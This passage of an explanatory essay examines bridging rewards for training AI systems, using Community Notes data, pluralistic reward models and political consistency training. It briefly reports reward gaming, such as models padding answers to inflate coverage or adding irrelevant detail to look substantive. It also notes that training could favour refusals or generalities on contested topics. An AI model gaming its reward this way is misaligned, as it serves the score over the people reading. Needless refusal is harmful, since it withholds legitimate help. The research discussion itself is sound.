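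| Favourable ratings tagged "unbiased language" | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Favourable ratings tagged "addresses claim" | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Critical ratings tagged "opinion/speculation" | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Critical ratings tagged "missing key points" | 38.4% | 39.0% |

Raters found the AI notes more neutral but not less substantive. The differences for "addresses claim" and "missing key points" were not statistically significant. The AI notes were also more negative in tone, perhaps because they contradicted the posts more directly. Their clearest stylistic fault was being harder to read.

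A note can therefore be inoffensive without being vague. But Li and Bakker prompted their models rather than training them on a bridging reward. If leaving out a figure raises the score by a hundredth, reinforcement learning can train a model to do so across thousands of notes, whereas a model that is only prompted doesn't learn from the score.

### Convergence on one style

The usual training objective explains why answers could become alike. If training finds the best possible balance between the reward and the drift penalty, the probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

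π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

Because the reward is in the exponent, a small difference in reward can have a large effect. Suppose a model starts by writing half its notes in a plain style and half in a livelier one, and the lively notes score 0.05 lower. Readers like the two styles almost equally, but with β = 0.02 the trained model writes 92% of its notes in the plain style. With β = 0.01, it writes 99% in the plain style.

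Any single reward, including average approval, can favour bland answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that link preference training to less varied answers, and describes trained models as recycling a small set of high-reward responses. Nobody seems to have measured the variety of a model's answers before and after training on a bridging score. Some loss of variety is likely, but we can't say whether it would be larger or smaller than with ordinary RLHF.

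A loss of variety would have wide effects on X because a few AI systems write many of the notes. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote half of the visible notes in May 2026, and it argues that the languages and topics they publish in reflect their algorithms' biases. If one of these systems tends to overlook a certain kind of claim, human contributors have to notice the gap and fill it.

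### Rewarding novelty

Li and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty as well as the predicted score. A model could get extra reward for writing in an unusual style, or for framing or researching a subject differently, and it could also learn from human-written notes. Part of the aim is to discover kinds of notes that work better than the familiar ones. They have not yet given a formula for the proposal or tested it in an experiment.

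The simplest version would be

R = B + w · N

where B is the predicted note intercept, N measures from 0 to 1 how much the note differs from others, and w is the weight of novelty. Consider three notes:

| Note | B | N | R at w = 0.05 | R at w = 0.2 | R at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Fresh | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Eccentric | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

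The bonus changes nothing at a low weight, but at a high one it makes the eccentric note win even though that note's predicted intercept is below the 0.40 that X requires. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the bonus only to notes predicted to meet that threshold.

Even then, the bonus would push the model toward unfamiliar notes, where a simulated jury's predictions are probably least reliable. A developer would need fresh human ratings to tell a good new approach from a mistake by the jury. The developer would also have to define novelty carefully, since rephrasing a note is easier than finding something new to say.

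### Which subjects get a note

The evidence on contested subjects is stronger. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same country and period (a month before each election to a week after it). The table shows the share of each group that reached Helpful status.

| Election | Notes about the election | All notes |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
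| UK general, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| French legislative, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| German federal, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status. Across all subjects, 12.0% of notes flagging a post as misleading became Helpful, 2.8% became Not Helpful, and the remaining 85.2% received neither status.

We would expect this pattern from a score that requires agreement between camps. It doesn't show how many good notes the algorithm held back, because election notes might also be worse on average, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check each note's accuracy. The gap was much larger in the United States than elsewhere. French election notes succeeded slightly more often than the average note worldwide, so a political subject doesn't always prevent agreement.

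Prominent accounts also seem to receive fewer Helpful notes. Among posts with a proposed note, 14.0% of those from unverified accounts received a Helpful note, compared with 9.7% of those from public-interest accounts that were verified before the platform changed its verification policy in 2022. The share for Elon Musk's posts was 3%. These figures exclude deleted posts. Users had deleted 33.4% of the posts with Helpful notes and 15.1% of the others, so the true shares are probably higher. Some of the difference between accounts may also come from how readily their owners delete posts.

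Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X partly chooses how much polarising content goes without a verdict, since it sets the threshold and the penalties in the scoring model. If X lowered the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30, with two camps at equal distances from zero and μ at 0.5, the midpoint of the camps' average ratings would have to be at least 0.80 instead of 0.90. More notes on contested subjects would appear, but one camp's average could be as low as 0.60, compared with 0.80 under the current threshold. According to *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), Meta's notes programme uses X's open-source algorithm, so Meta faces the same choice.

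### When raters stay away

A subject can also go without notes because too few people rate them. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) studied 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note. They asked 382 US adults how believable each post's claim was and how hard it would be to check, with two people per post. Of the posts judged easiest to check, 9.3% had a Helpful note, compared with 5.0% of those judged hardest.

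Contributors proposed as many notes on the hard claims, but fewer people rated those notes. Each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings for the best note on a post. Most of the drop was in "helpful" ratings, and the number of "not helpful" ratings did not change significantly. This suggests that raters skipped the notes, since more disagreement should have brought more negative ratings.

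The claims that were harder to check also tended to be more believable. Of the posts that were both plausible and hard to check, 4.6% received a Helpful note, compared with 10.5% of the easy ones. Separately, GPT-4.1 did not rate the harder claims as more likely to be true, so raters were probably not just declining to correct accurate posts.

Wack and colleagues attribute the pattern to raters' reluctance to make an effort, but they did not observe raters' reasons. Notes on hard claims also cited fewer sources and were more often criticised for missing key points, so weaker notes may explain part of the gap. The two people who judged the same post often disagreed, which makes the measure of difficulty noisy. This noise would usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

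For training, missing ratings are easier to deal with than disagreement. A simulated jury rates every draft, however hard the claim is to check, although it would have fewer examples of hard claims to learn from. A developer with a recruited panel could assign people to rate these claims. *Patterns in Fact-Checking for Community Notes on Xitter* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a talk by Wack, lists similar remedies for X, including higher pay for rating hard claims and passing stalled ones to professional fact-checkers. None of these remedies would bring agreement where the camps have rated the notes and still disagree.

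### Whether low scores teach a model to avoid a subject

Low scores on a subject don't automatically teach a model to avoid it, because the form of reinforcement learning described earlier compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose three answers to a question about abortion score 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, while three answers to a question about a scam score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. After subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The model therefore gets an equally strong training signal from both questions.

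Rewarding only answers that pass a fixed threshold would remove that signal, because with a threshold of 0.40 all three answers about abortion would receive zero. A developer could keep the signal by using the score itself as the reward and applying the threshold only when deciding what to publish.

Avoidance becomes a bigger problem when a model or its operator can choose the subject. X lets AI writers publish more notes a day if they have a higher success rate. An AI writer whose notes succeeded as often as those about the US election, with none rated Not Helpful, would have a hit rate of 6.9% and could publish fewer than 50 notes a day. At the success rate of notes about scams, it could publish up to 500. These rates come from notes people wrote before AI writers joined, but they show why a developer might focus on scams.

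A chatbot can't choose what people ask, but it can avoid contested topics by refusing or answering in generalities. If raters on both sides dislike a refusal less than a substantive answer, training will favour refusals. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on publicly chosen principles declined to give opinions more often, though bridging may not have been the cause.

### Vague answers and specific answers that both sides accept

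Bridging doesn't have to reward vagueness. Suppose someone asks whether a city should raise its minimum wage. A model could reply vaguely that there are good arguments on both sides and that much depends on local conditions, or it could give the best estimates of the effects on pay and jobs, explain where studies conflict, and identify the value judgement that remains. People on both sides could accept either answer, so which one scores higher depends on what the developer asks them.

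| Question to raters | Vague answer | Product | Specific answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this answer acceptable?" | 90% and 90% | 0.81 | 80% and 70% | 0.56 |
| "Did this answer help you understand the issue?" | 40% and 40% | 0.16 | 80% and 70% | 0.56 |

In this example, the vague answer wins only when raters are asked whether they can accept it. Community Notes is closer to the second case, because raters judge whether a note is helpful and can report missing points. Training on such ratings would reward specific answers to some extent, if raters know enough to notice what a note leaves out.

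No published study seems to have trained a model on cross-group approval and then separately measured how informative its answers were. The Habermas Machine provides indirect evidence against the objection, since a separate panel found its statements more informative than those of human mediators, but it used approval to choose among drafts, not as a training reward. A direct test would train one model on a bridging score and another on average approval. People from both camps would read the answers and take a short quiz on the facts and each side's main arguments. If the bridging reward made answers less informative, readers of the first model's answers should score lower.

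### Rewarding an answer for covering several views

Researchers have also designed rewards that penalise omission. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a model to present several views in one answer. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable at a given time.

Each training question comes with a list of reference views. A smaller model compares the meaning of the views in an answer with the references and matches them one to one, so the answer can't get credit twice for the same point. The reward has three parts:

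- Coverage, the share of reference views that the answer includes, adds up to 1.5.
- Uniqueness, the share of the answer's views that are distinct from one another, adds up to 0.3.
- Correct formatting adds up to 0.2.

Suppose there are five reference views and an answer lists four views, two of which are equivalent. If the answer matches three of the references, its coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness is 3/4. Dropping a controversial view would lower its coverage but might raise its score under a bridging reward.

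The main test measured how often answers matched the reference views closely enough to pass a set threshold. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, passed 31.5% of the time when prompted to include several views, and 78.9% of the time after training, without that prompt. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, passed 52.4% of the time with the prompt. The trained models had an advantage because the test questions came from the same dataset as their training data. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, training raised the score of the larger Qwen3-8B from 0.337 to 0.428, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441.

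Fu and colleagues also trained a version without the uniqueness reward. It covered almost as many views, but its answers kept getting longer during training because the model padded them to raise its coverage. Weighting uniqueness as heavily as coverage lowered the coverage score on questions with five reference views from 54.6 to 43.7, and raised uniqueness only from 97.7% to 99.0%. A novelty bonus for Community Notes would need similar tuning.

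This reward makes it harder to leave out contested views, but it doesn't measure whether people think the answer describes their view fairly. A language model wrote the original reference views, which people then reviewed. An answer that lists views can also avoid a conclusion that the evidence supports, for instance by presenting a false medical claim as one perspective among several. A developer could combine the two approaches by asking each camp whether the answer represents its position fairly, and multiplying the two approval rates.

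### Keeping several reward functions

Halpern and colleagues try to preserve disagreement by training several reward functions instead of one. Each function has a weight, and the collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that rank the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 70% of people prefer A to B, the functions that rank A higher must have a total weight of 0.7.

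If 70% of people prefer A to B, a single reward function that ranks A higher treats the preference as unanimous, so its squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two functions with opposite rankings and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have no error on this pair. Halpern and colleagues proved that a small collection of functions can be accurate on average. For a mean squared error of ε, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally hard, so they approximate one. They train one reward model, measure which preferences it fails to explain, train the next on what remains, and then adjust the weights.

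Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets, three rated by humans and one by models. On all four, two to four reward models predicted the split in raters' preferences better than any single reward function could, even one that always picked the majority's choice. The reward models also ranked new answers differently from one another. However, the researchers did not fine-tune a separate language model on each reward function, so the experiment does not show whether the trained models would also write different text.

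A developer could use such a collection to show users a range of answers, merge those answers into one statement, let each person choose a reward function that suits them, or pick one at random for each request. Random choice would directly counter convergence on a single style.

The collection can't replace a bridging score, though, because it doesn't identify the camps. Many different populations could produce the same split on every pair of answers, so the reward functions may not match any real groups. Taking the lowest of their scores, as max-min bridging does with groups, wouldn't guarantee support on both sides of a real dispute. Halpern and colleagues also say that calibration may be unsuitable for highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that relying too much on refusals would make a system less useful.

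### Rewarding balance without fence-sitting

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, come closest to separating empty balance from useful balance. They give a model paired requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and measure how evenly it treats the two in tone and framing (Sentiment Consistency) and how directly and fully it answers (Helpfulness Consistency). A model that hedges on everything does well on the first measure and badly on the second, while a model that enthusiastically argues whatever it is asked does badly on the first and well on the second.

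Their method, Political Consistency Training, uses both measures. For prompts that train balance, the reward is

R = r_bias · r_help

The reward is the product of two factors, r_bias and r_help. A judge model compares each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, and r_bias is highest when the answer falls midway between them. The second factor, r_help, is large for a substantive answer, small for a noncommittal one and zero for broken output, so a perfectly balanced answer that says almost nothing still gets a low reward. A separate set of prompts trains helpfulness alone.

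Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts of each kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 during testing.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models tested | 47.4% | 87.6% |

Both measures rose together, so greater balance doesn't have to make answers less helpful. But when Phan and colleagues used the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for Claude as a prompt, Sentiment Consistency rose and Helpfulness Consistency fell by about the same amount. Prompting for balance can therefore produce the blandness that critics expect, unless something also rewards substance.

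The experiment did not test bridging, because nobody from either political side rated the answers. A language model wrote the examples that define left and right, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that any slant in those examples would shift what counts as balanced. They also note that the midpoint between two positions isn't necessarily one that people agree on. The 50 pairs of topics are mostly about US and Western politics, and each test is a single exchange.

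A developer could keep the structure of this reward and replace the midpoint judgement with a bridging score. In the minimum wage example, when raters judged only whether an answer was acceptable, the vague answer had a product of 0.81 and the specific answer 0.56. If a grader gave them 0.2 and 0.9 for substance, multiplying the scores would give rewards of 0.16 and 0.50, and training would favour the specific answer. The grader would need its own protection against reward hacking, since a model could add irrelevant detail to look substantive.

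### Shared notes and personal assistants

How much blandness matters depends on what the text is for. A Community Note has a few dozen words to inform everyone who reads a post, including those who agree with the post. An inoffensive tone may help them accept the correction, and a reader who sees one note at a time loses little if other notes sound the same. If the camps can't agree on any note, showing none may also protect trust in the notes that do appear. But the misleading post then stays uncorrected, and the election figures suggest that this happens more often on subjects where voters need accurate information.

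The case for accepting blandness is much weaker for a personal assistant. Someone who asks for a funny wedding speech or the best argument for a policy doesn't need an answer that strangers with opposing views would also like. A reward function suited to the person or the task would usually work better. Even when a user asks about a political dispute, a neutral tone is useful only if the answer also explains what the dispute is about.
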